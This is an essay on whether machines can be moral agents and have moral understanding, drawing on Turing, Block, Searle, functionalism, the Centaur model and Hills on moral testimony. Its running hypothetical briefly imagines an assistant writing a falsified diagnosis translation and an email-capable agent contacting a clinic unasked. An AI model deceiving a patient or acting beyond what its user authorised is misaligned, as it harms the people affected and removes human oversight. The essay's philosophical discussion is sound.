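# Moral understanding in machines: thinking like a human and behaving like one

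## The claim and the terms it uses

Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Someone who has it can explain the reason, follow another person's explanation of it, and judge a new case on their own. Philosophers have traditionally applied the term "moral agent" only to human beings, and until recently few machines gave them much reason to reconsider. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reopened the question of whether a machine could be a moral agent. Their developers train them to predict text and then to answer questions, and the models reply fluently to moral questions about as readily as to practical ones.

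A common opinion is that machines can think in ways similar to humans but cannot behave as moral actors who understand cultural and social values. It appears in religious teaching, company blogs and philosophy papers, and the people who hold it differ on what they think machines lack.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) gave a religious version of the claim in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on artificial intelligence. In the part that the National Herald reprinted as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he grants that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence and often outdo people in speed, but denies that they have a conscience. He writes that they do not judge good and evil, bear no responsibility for consequences, and "do not understand what they produce", since they lack the feelings, relationships and spiritual life through which people grow wise.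 Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, a Scale Labs post about a new test of moral reasoning, make a similar claim without the theology. They write that models seem more and more like someone, yet do not fundamentally understand the values that people project onto them. They start from this claim as the reason for having a test, while Keshet (2026) argues for it in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He allows that a model's outputs are coherent and open to moral evaluation, but holds that the model does not own them as commitments and that no reasons guide them.

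Some of the people who build the systems are less sure. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, spoke at the encyclical's presentation in Vatican City. According to Business Standard's *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, he said his team had found "evidence of introspection" in models, and internal states that work like joy, fear and unease, but admitted he did not know what this meant. The columnist who reported the remarks wanted to see the evidence, and put the burden of proof on anyone who believes such claims.

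The word "cannot" is also ambiguous, since it might cover only the systems of 2026 or every machine anyone could ever build. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that he does not believe current systems have moral competence but that future ones might, which is why he wants tests for it. Keshet's argument is broader, because it would apply to any system that ultimately works by learned probabilities. Leo XIV himself warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly.

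### Three readings of "behave"

The word "behave" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a man's 74-year-old mother has cancer, and the hospital sends a letter in a language she cannot read. He pastes it into an AI assistant and asks for a translation that leaves out the diagnosis, plus a cheerful message to his sisters so that nobody reveals it. He says that in his family the children bear news like this themselves, and that telling her would be cruel.

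The assistant could write the false translation, or it could refuse and add a paragraph on patients' rights, which the son might fairly find insulting. Suppose instead that it declines to falsify the letter, acknowledges that he is trying to protect her, and offers to help him find out how much she wants to know and prepare questions for her doctor. Many people, though not all, would call that a decent reply. Families differ on whether shielding a parent is an ordinary duty of love or takes away decisions that belong to her, and the claim's phrase "cultural and social values" refers to differences like this. Did the assistant behave as a moral actor?

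**Outward behaviour** is what a system says and does, described without reference to its reasons. If "behave" means this, the reply itself is the evidence. Without knowing how the assistant works, people who know something about such families could read the reply, along with a few hundred replies to similar requests, and judge whether they are as good as a sensible friend's.

"Behave" can also mean **acting for a moral reason**, that is, doing something because of the consideration that makes it right. The assistant may have declined because the mother has a claim to know about her own body. Or it could have given the same reply only because replies that helped to hide medical facts got low marks during its training. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes the distinction philosophers usually rely on. When John drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating, his act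 is an action, because his beliefs and fears explain it. When he blinks because sand has got into his eye, the blink is mere behaviour, because only a physical cause explains it. On this reading, the dispute is over which kind of explanation fits the assistant's reply.

**Answerability** is being open to demands to justify one's conduct, and to blame, apology and remorse. Suppose the son takes the advice and talks to his mother that same night, but he handles it badly and she refuses to see him for a month. If a friend had advised him, the friend would owe him an explanation and might feel remorse. If he reproaches the assistant, it will produce an apology, but that does not settle whether anyone has apologised or whether there is anything there that can bear blame.

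People who make the claim seldom say which of these they mean, though different evidence bears on each. Leo XIV concedes that AI may imitate behaviour, and Keshet concedes that outputs can be good or bad by moral standards. Their denials are about reasons and responsibility. Reading "cannot behave morally" as a prediction about what the assistant will write to the son makes it a much stronger claim about conduct than either of them makes.

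### Moral agents and moral patients

"Moral actor" is close to "moral agent", a term philosophers have long analyzed. On the standard conception that Brey sets out, a moral agent is a being that can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to keep to moral standards, and that is responsible for what it does. His example is someone who finds a wallet. The finder weighs moral and other considerations, judges that handing it to the police is right, forms the intention to do so, and acts on it. If he keeps the money, people blame him because they believe he could and should have done otherwise. They don't blame a toddler who pockets the wallet or a dog that chews it.

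A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the underlying idea as mattering morally for one's own sake. An infant is the clearest case, since anyone can wrong it but it can't yet wrong others. Most adults, like the mother with the letter, are both agents and patients. On the encyclopedia's account, a reason to treat something well need not be a reason for its sake. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other people, a reason that gives the animals themselves no moral standing. Similarly, a company that forbids customers to abuse a chatbot because it worries about the habit's effect on them has taken no view on whether the chatbot is a patient.

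Whether the assistant can wrong the mother is a separate question from whether the son can wrong the assistant. The claim concerns only the first, which is about moral agency, though arguments that agency requires feeling connect the two.

Some authors use "moral agent" far more broadly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many discussions of artificial moral agents borrow "agent" from software engineering, where questions of rights and responsibilities do not arise. It cites a scale by the philosopher James Moor that runs from machines with some ethical impact, such as robot jockeys, to full ethical agents, which can make and justify ethical judgements. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) separate morality from responsibility. They define an agent as anything that responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can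 change the rules by which it does so. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold that an observer can define on its visible behaviour, and evil if any action violates it. This definition requires neither free will nor mental states. An AI assistant could pass this test fairly easily, but the son could not conclude from this whether he may blame it. Brey also discusses looser views, on which even a speed bump is a moral agent because it enforces a rule about driving slowly. He objects that this usage hides important differences between people and artefacts, and proposes calling the speed bump a "moral factor" instead.

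People who make this claim usually have the demanding sense in mind, so pointing to a speed bump would not persuade anyone who doubts that a machine could be a moral actor.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, May and researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, however they come about, while moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. May summarizes the difference in UAB Reporter by saying that you can "perform well but not understand."

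His examples show what a relevant consideration is. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge takes the party into account but ignores whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

We can do the same with the diagnosis. Suppose two assistants both decline to falsify the letter, and so perform equally on this request. We then add that last year the mother told her doctor she never wants to hear bad news about her health and that her son should deal with it. This should change what counts as good advice, perhaps a lot. If one assistant's reply takes account of it and the other's is word for word the same as before, there is some reason to think that only the first was ever responding to the mother's interest in knowing.

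*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that most ethics tests for language models have measured performance. The word "competence" also has more than one meaning. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) start with a meaning similar to May's: the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and produce judgements that fit the context. They then mention a strong sense, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and conclude that current models lack competence in that sense. A model could therefore meet May's definition but not the strong one, so people could agree on the facts about it and still disagree about whether it is competent.

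### How a language model is made

How much of this a machine could have depends partly on what the machine is, and the outline is not hard to follow.

Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They run the text through a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. After trillions of these corrections, the network predicts text very well. To generate new text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities (the "sampling" in Keshet's title), adds it to the end and repeats. The collected text includes advice columns, sermons, court judgments and family quarrels on internet forums, so a good predictor has to learn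 many regularities in how people talk about right and wrong.

However, a pure predictor only continues text. Given the son's message, it might write a second message from another worried son. Developers therefore train it further on feedback. People write model answers for it to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the same billions of numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers also write down principles and have another model grade answers against them. No programmer needs to write a rule against deceiving patients, because any tendency the assistant has to decline the son's request can come from the text and the feedback. This is why Leo XIV calls such systems more "cultivated" than "built". He adds that their answers reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained them.

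The last step makes the model an agent in the software sense, which doesn't imply moral agency. Developers put it inside a program that supplies a goal and a set of tools, such as web search, email or a calendar. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. With access to the son's email, the assistant could go beyond advising him and write to the clinic, asking it to send him all further letters.

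Models often produce **stated reasoning**, which is text presented as the reasons for an answer. It may come before the answer, as working, or afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation. For example, "Your mother may want a say in her treatment" is stated reasoning. Models generate it token by token, like the rest of their output, so we should check both whether the reasons are good and whether they affected the answer.

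A model's moral explanations do not always fit its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded the explanations 13 models gave on six moral dilemmas by stage of moral development, and found that some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. Such a mismatch is a good reason to distrust the explanation, but a match is weaker evidence than it looks that the explanation is accurate, because a model might reach a verdict for one reason and give a fitting justification based on another.

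### Advice and delegated action

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, March 2026) describes two roles that language models increasingly fill: moral adviser, and autonomous agent making decisions with ethical content. These roles make the question of moral understanding urgent. May told UAB Reporter in April 2026 that, in recent studies, many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Freire and colleagues point out that such results are about how people rate the text, which leaves open whether there is any moral understanding behind it.

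When an assistant only gives advice, a person reads the reply and can ignore it. The son may decide that the assistant has misjudged his family. When an agent emails the clinic directly, that check can be missing, and he may learn what it did only when the clinic writes back. May and his co-authors also consider higher-stakes decisions, such as allocating organs for transplant. For these, they think proof of competence would be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale.

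The claim starts from the premise that machines can think in a human way, so this report must first cover how thinking like a human relates to behaving like one. It then covers what moral understanding consists of, followed by its parts, roughly in the order someone facing the son's request would need them: noticing what matters and weighing it, reaching a verdict for the right reasons, knowing his family's norms and perhaps having some share in them, caring what happens to his mother (if understanding requires feeling at all), acting on the judgement, and answering for it afterwards.

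## Thinking like a human and behaving like one

AI researchers have long treated human-like thought and human-like behaviour as separate goals. In their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort the field's aims along two lines. Some researchers want systems that resemble people, while others want systems that are rational. Some care about how a system thinks, while others care only about how it behaves. This gives four aims:

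| | Thought | Behaviour |
|--|--|--|
| Like a human | Thinking humanly: solving a problem by the steps a person would use | Acting humanly: behaving so that people cannot tell the system from a person |
| Rational | Thinking rationally: drawing correct inferences | Acting rationally: choosing what best achieves an objective, given what the system knows |

It is hard to show that a machine thinks like a human, because researchers first need a theory of how people think. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early program called the General Problem Solver, checked its solutions and also compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. Most later researchers have aimed instead at rational action, where the developer supplies the objective and the system only has to pursue it well.

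None of the four is the same as acting morally. An assistant that acted exactly as people do would sometimes write the son's false translation, because some people would. A machine could therefore be morally better because it didn't behave like a human. A rational assistant would do whatever best served its objective, so it might also write the false translation if its objective were to satisfy the son.

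### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from another room. An interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's place. In Russell and Norvig's terms, this is a test of acting humanly.

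Many people remember the Turing test as having a pass mark, which a machine meets if interrogators make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about how machines would perform around the year 2000.

Turing saw that a machine might fail his test because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does pass. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine doesn't think. He also ruled that the players may brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations." He wanted to avoid penalizing a machine for losing a beauty contest, but the rule also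 leaves much of moral life untested. A player can describe how it would sit with a frightened mother after a diagnosis, but the interrogator can't check whether it would. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* proposes a Total Turing Test, which adds everything a person can do with a body, though the paper concedes that no such test can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

Language models now do well at the original Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people and had each interrogator chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. The figure for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%, which suggests that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

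Most of the judges made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They most often cited linguistic style when explaining their verdicts. The study is good evidence that a model can behave like a human in a short chat, but we can infer little from it about the model's thinking or morals.

### Behaviour without thought

Long before any machine came close to passing a Turing test, philosophers had asked what passing would prove. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour despite having no intelligence.

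The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers stores every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might choose those replies by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

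Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only copies each one's moves to the other board. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

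The list could also include the son's request, with a tactful reply that a kind programmer wrote years earlier. The machine would copy out that reply. The son would get good advice, but no process in the machine would have taken his mother into account.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this argument. He replies that we can tell the machine lacks intelligence from its linguistic behaviour, not from how it works inside. If he is right, Block's case gives us no reason to examine a machine's inner processes.

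Even if Block is right, a language model differs from his machine because nobody listed its replies in advance, and it answers messages that no one has typed before. Block allows that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

Some direct evidence also indicates that models trained on prediction do more than look things up. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. This makes the comparison with a list much weaker, though it doesn't show that a model represents a patient's interests in the same way. Part of Block's worry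 remains, because a model may still echo its training text in places, for example when a request closely resembles a letter that an advice columnist answered decades ago.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued more broadly that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding. He imagines a man who knows only English, sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and the man uses the book to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does. If the son wrote in Chinese, the man might send back a wise and gentle answer without knowing that anyone was ill.

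The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that even though the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rule book and slips of paper does. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answers that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

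This argument seems less decisive than Searle thinks. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that asking the English speaker tells us nothing about the other. Searle finds this absurd, but calling it that comes close to assuming his conclusion.

The two arguments also differ in how much they would prove about current systems. Block's applies only to machines with very crude processing, and he leaves open what richer processing might achieve. Searle's applies to every program, however complex, so if it works, it covers language models no matter how much their replies improve.

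### Thought without matching behaviour

The opposite case is a mind whose thoughts don't show in its behaviour. Hilary Putnam used such a case to argue against behaviourism, the view that being in a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. In the extreme version, which Block retells, "super-super-spartans" are in pain but have no disposition to show it in any way, even by admitting to it. If such people are possible, pain can't be a disposition to behave as if in pain.

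Block extends the point to machines. A machine might be intelligent but never act intelligently if its programming makes it believe that doing so is not in its interest. Similarly, an assistant might recognize that the mother has a claim to know her diagnosis but never show this in anything it writes or does.

Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with a less exotic argument, that what a mental state makes someone do depends on their other mental states. A person who wants an ice cream will reach for it only if they know it is an ice cream and aren't worried about owing a favour in return. Moral judgements work like this too. The son may believe that his mother has a right to the truth and still ask for the false translation, because he dreads what the truth will do to her. His request would not show that he has no moral beliefs. A single mismatch between judgement and conduct,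 in a person or a machine, is therefore weak evidence that the judgement is missing.

### Whether the claim holds together

Sceptics about AI usually accept that machines can behave like humans but deny that they can think like them. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt." Searle's argument follows the same pattern. The view that machines can think like humans but cannot behave as moral actors reverses it.

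Turing discussed a group of similar objections, in which people admit that machines can do many things but insist that they will never do X. His examples of X include being kind, falling in love and telling right from wrong. He thought people mostly came to these views by generalizing from the limited machines they had seen. He also suspected that many of the objections were really about consciousness, and that the people making them would dismiss any method a machine might use to do X as too mechanical to count. If he was right, those people were not arguing about behaviour, and neither are Leo XIV and Keshet.

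Functionalism, one popular theory of mind, makes it difficult to claim coherently that a machine thinks like a human but doesn't behave like one. It defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, not by what the state is made of. Unlike behaviourism, it includes what goes on between input and output. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists think behaviourists attribute minds to things that don't have them.

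For a functionalist, judging that it would be wrong to deceive the mother is a state with a certain role. It can arise when someone learns that she knows nothing of her illness. It combines with beliefs about what she would want, and it tends to make the person respond by, for example, refusing to help, warning the son or feeling guilty about going along.

Suppose a machine has a state that arises in the right circumstances and leads to the right inferences, but can never influence what the machine does. That state lacks a large part of the role that a human judgement plays, so a functionalist has little reason to call the two the same. Similarly, a device that registers the temperature but switches nothing on or off is a thermometer, and it would be odd to call it a thermostat that can't act.

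The super-spartans don't support the claim. Their pain still plays its usual role, because it distracts them, makes them want it to stop, and would make them groan if they didn't have a stronger wish to stay silent. A functionalist can likewise accept that a machine makes a moral judgement it doesn't show, if something blocks the judgement from affecting its behaviour. For example, a developer might have trained an assistant never to volunteer moral advice. But the machine could then behave differently if the developer removed the block, so it would be wrong to say that it "cannot".

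The obvious reply is that thought and motivation are separable. On this view, a person who judges that deceiving the mother is wrong and acts on that judgment has both a belief about what is right and a desire to do what is right. A machine might have the belief without the desire. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an action right without being at all motivated to do it. If that is possible, Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity is useful. An intelligent being who doesn't want to act intelligently lacks the disposition to do so but keeps the capacity, because it would act intelligently if its motives were different. Likewise, a machine with moral beliefs but no moral desires would have the capacity for moral conduct and lack only the disposition.

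This makes the claim coherent but weaker, because developers can supply some kind of motive. They can reward honest replies in training or write honesty into an agent's goals, much as an employer can get honest work out of someone who cares only about his wages. The machine would then behave honestly, but it would still lack concern for the mother, or perhaps the right reason for acting. The reply therefore helps only those who meant something more demanding than outward behaviour.

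Someone could also reject functionalism, usually because of cases like Searle's Chinese room, where the right organization is present but the mind seems to be missing. But people who find such cases convincing will generally doubt that machines think at all, so they will give up the half of the claim that credits machines with thinking.

### Whether machines think like humans

The claim that a machine thinks like a human needs evidence of its own. The most ambitious attempt to provide it is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Helmholtz Munich, one of the institutes behind the model, titled its press release *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

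The researchers first compiled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, written out as text. In one experiment people choose between two slot machines, and in another they predict the weather from tarot cards. The researchers then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict which option each participant chose. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

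To test the result, they trained on 90% of the participants and kept back the other 10%. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. The score for that choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person actually picked, and the researchers averaged this over all the choices:

score = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(option chosen)

Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect prediction and about 0.69 for guessing between two options. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialized models from cognitive science 0.56. This means Centaur gave the option people chose a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments that had a specialized model.

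Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks it had not been trained on. It still predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option, or used logical reasoning problems. Another test used moral decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The paper reports that Centaur captured these decisions well and that its training data contained nothing like them, although the press release lists moral dilemmas among the behaviours that Psych-101 covers.

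These results are impressive, but they concern prediction, and critics deny that prediction shows a shared process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition." Centaur includes no proposed mechanism for how people might make choices. Critics add that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data from non-humans or from imaginary people whose behaviour contradicts everything psychologists know about humans.

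Critics argue that the method used to train Centaur could have produced an equally good model of something else. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players' moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, and that people in the original study had shown the same pattern. This result doesn't address the criticism, because the test was run on Centaur after it had been trained on human data.

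*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring that a model shares people's cognitive mechanisms because it replicates their behaviour, and proposes a framework for interpreting an AI system's performance. Work on other models has also treated matching human behaviour as the goal. *Who are you?* notes that most earlier work on models of individual people measured how closely a model's survey answers or choices in games matched those of the real person.

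But Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur against people's response times and brain activity. The more uncertain Centaur was about a choice, the longer people tended to take to make it, and its uncertainty predicted response times better than the other models' did. Centaur's internal states also predicted brain activity consistently better than Llama's for 94 people playing a game in a scanner. For people reading simple sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely significant.

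This is the kind of evidence that Newell and Simon looked for, but it is indirect, because the response times come from how uncertain the model's output is, not from any steps it goes through. Freire and colleagues warn that being able to read information out of a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it, and that two systems can have similar internal patterns while responding to different features of the input. The Centaur team seems to have become more careful about its title. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), had the subtitle "a foundation model of human cognition", while the published title uses only the words "predict and capture" for what the model does with cognition. The text of the *Nature* paper keeps the stronger phrase, but its conclusion leaves a unified theory of cognition for future research.

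If the critics are right that Centaur reaches its predictions differently from humans, then it doesn't think like a human, but it may still think. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

The evidence from Centaur also makes it hard to claim that a machine thinks like a human but doesn't behave like one. Most of the reason to believe that Centaur thinks like us is that it can reproduce our choices, some of them moral. Anyone who accepts this as evidence of thought has already accepted that Centaur behaves like us, at least when choosing between set options. Rejecting it, as the critics do, means giving up the best evidence that Centaur thinks like us.

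### What each reading of "behave" needs as evidence

If "behave" means outward behaviour, judging it requires a lot of evidence about conduct. That evidence has to include what agents do with their tools as well as what they write, because an assistant that can email the clinic can give the practical demonstrations that Turing ruled out. Some researchers have built moral versions of the Turing test, but human-likeness is a poor standard for judging conduct, because an assistant could seem thoroughly human and still deceive the mother.

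Showing that a machine acted for a moral reason requires evidence about what produced its conduct. Researchers could add the mother's wish not to hear bad news to the request and check whether the advice changes, but Block's machine would pass this test because its list also includes a sensible reply to the changed request. To rule out such a machine, researchers have to look inside the model. They could find whatever represents the mother's wishes, alter it and see whether the advice changes, as the Othello researchers did with their model's representation of the board.

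Neither a Turing test score nor a good fit to ten million key presses helps much in judging whether an assistant is answerable for its advice. Researchers can test whether it can recall the advice and either defend it or admit the mistake, and whether the son's reproach changes how it behaves after the conversation ends. They can't settle by experiment alone whether he would be right to blame it, because that also depends on what blame is for and on who else, such as the developer, should answer for the advice.

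## What moral understanding consists of

A student may know from her tutor that plagiarism is wrong, and that it is wrong because it is a form of theft. But if she has no idea whether that reason applies to buying a classmate's essay, or to reusing half of one she wrote last year, it seems odd to say that she understands why plagiarism is wrong.

Some philosophers think a person without moral understanding lacks certain abilities, while others think she just doesn't know enough yet. Their dispute affects what a test of a machine's moral understanding should measure, and whether a system that learned its ethics from other people's words could pass it.

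### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains moral understanding as a set of abilities, which she had first listed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Let p be a moral proposition, such as "plagiarism is wrong", and let q be the reason it is true, such as "plagiarism is a form of theft". Someone understands why p if she judges that p, judges that q is the reason, and in the right circumstances can:

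1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in her own words
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
4. conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true, where q′ and p′ resemble q and p without being identical to them
5. give q as the explanation when she learns that p
6. give q′ as the explanation when she learns that p′

The proposition also has to be true. Nobody can understand why plagiarism is admirable, because it isn't.

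Together, these six abilities make up what Hills calls "cognitive control". A person who has it can apply the link between a reason and a verdict to other cases. Hills compares this to know-how, like swimming or riding a bike, which people get from practice and can't easily pick up from an explanation. Since people can be better or worse at each of the six, understanding comes in degrees. The student who can repeat the point about theft but gets stuck on the classmate's offer has a little understanding, and a tutor who can also explain how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement has more.

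Hills argues that knowing why an act is wrong isn't enough for moral understanding. In her example, Mary has thought about vegetarianism for a long time, and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that it is wrong and why. But Eleanor can't work out what follows for fish, or for animals that farmers raise in better conditions.

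### Plagiarism as theft

The philosopher Michel Croce uses plagiarism as an example when discussing how people pass on moral understanding. The example also works well as a test for a language model. The main difficulty is that the model's training text contains many student handbooks and honour codes, so for each ability, a tester has to ask whether the model could produce the same answer from stored text alone.

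| Ability | What would count as passing | Could memorised text fake it? |
|--|--|--|
| Follow an explanation | The model finds the fault in "plagiarism is theft because the author no longer has the text" | A paraphrase of a sound explanation, easily. Finding an unfamiliar fault is harder to fake |
| Explain in its own words | It gets the point across to a seven-year-old who has never heard of intellectual property | Mostly, because such explanations are common |
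| Conclude that plagiarism is wrong because it is theft | It condemns the practice from a description that never uses the word "plagiarism" | Yes, if the description resembles familiar ones |
| Judge a similar case from a similar reason | It concludes that a manager wronged a junior colleague by presenting her design as his own, and reconsiders if she was his paid ghostwriter | Hard, if the cases are new |
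| Supply the reason why plagiarism is wrong | It mentions taking credit for someone else's work, and not just the penalty for getting caught | Very easily |
| Supply a similar reason for a similar wrong | It explains what is wrong with submitting an essay bought from a willing classmate, without calling it theft | Only if the text discusses that case |

A model can easily give the reason for a moral judgment, because the question and its answer appear together in many handbooks. Asking the model to use its own words is not a much better test of understanding, because models seldom copy a sentence exactly, even when the idea is entirely standard.

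The faulty explanation, which calls plagiarism theft, is a better test. A thief usually deprives the owner of the thing stolen, but a plagiarist takes only the credit, and the author still has every word. To follow the explanation, a model has to interpret "theft" in a slightly unusual sense.

The bought essay is an even better example. The classmate agreed to sell it and doesn't want credit, so the student hasn't stolen anything from him. She does wrong by deceiving her examiner and gaining an unfair advantage over the other students. A model that calls this theft may have learned only which words go with cheating. If it identifies the deception instead, it has a reason to revise its account of ordinary plagiarism, which also deceives readers.

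Universities have written a lot about bought essays, and a machine could repeat what they say, so a careful tester would invent cases. Suppose each family in a village has its own pattern for knitted jumpers, and a newcomer copies her neighbour's. Whether she has done anything like plagiarism depends on what the patterns are for. If people read a pattern as a claim to have designed it, she may have taken credit that isn't hers. If the pattern only helps families recognise their fishermen at sea, copying it raises a different problem.

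A tester could also ask why it is wrong for a president to read out a speech that an aide wrote. Most people would say it isn't wrong, because everybody knows that presidents have speechwriters. If they are right, there is no wrong to explain, and a fluent explanation of one would count against the model.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa (2017) argues that Eleanor and Mary are in the same kind of mental state. She thinks both have knowledge, and Mary has more of it because she knows how farmers keep and slaughter animals and Eleanor doesn't.

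Sliwa separates the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it, much as we separate colour vision from seeing that an apple is red. The capacity is the ability to acquire knowledge of right and wrong when the relevant evidence is available. A person has an instance of understanding when she knows enough about why something is right or wrong.

Sliwa suggests measuring how much people know by which possibilities they can recognise and rule out. She doesn't count facts, because it isn't clear whether someone who learns that it was a dark and stormy night has learned one fact or three. When a doctor tells two friends of a dead man that he had small cell lung cancer, a friend with no medical training can rule out a heart attack and a car crash. A friend who is also a doctor learns more from the same words, because that friend can rule out large cell lung cancer as well.

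How much someone must grasp to count as understanding something depends on the context. You can say at dinner with friends that you understand why smoking causes lung cancer, but you might hesitate at a conference of lung specialists. Similarly, a language model might count as understanding why plagiarism is wrong when we compare it with a new student, but not when we compare it with someone who has spent twenty years on misconduct panels.

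Amber Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, had already defended a similar reduction. She equates understanding why P with knowing why P, and treats degrees of understanding as knowledge of fuller explanations:

- Degree 1: knowing that (P because Q)
- Degree 2: knowing that (P because (Q and ((P because Q) because R)))

In the plagiarism case, Q might be that the plagiarist takes credit for someone else's work, and R might be that people deserve recognition for what they make. Someone at the second degree knows the reason and why it is a reason, and further degrees continue the pattern. Riaz thinks a person who knew full enough explanations could be expected to have abilities like the six, so there is no need for a separate mental act of "grasping".

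She also thinks that Hills asks too much of beginners, because on Hills's account a person who completely lacked one of the six abilities would have no understanding. A philosophy student who sees why Anselm's argument for the existence of God fails, but can't yet see why Descartes's similar argument does, has surely understood something.

Hills's main argument against the reduction concerns luck. Suppose all but one of a school's history textbooks are wildly inaccurate, and by chance you get the accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you understand why he was evil, but that you were too lucky to know why. Sliwa replies that you can use an ability and end up with a true belief without the ability having succeeded. If you look at an apple-shaped box that happens to have a real apple hidden inside, you may correctly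 believe there is an apple in front of you, but you don't see one.

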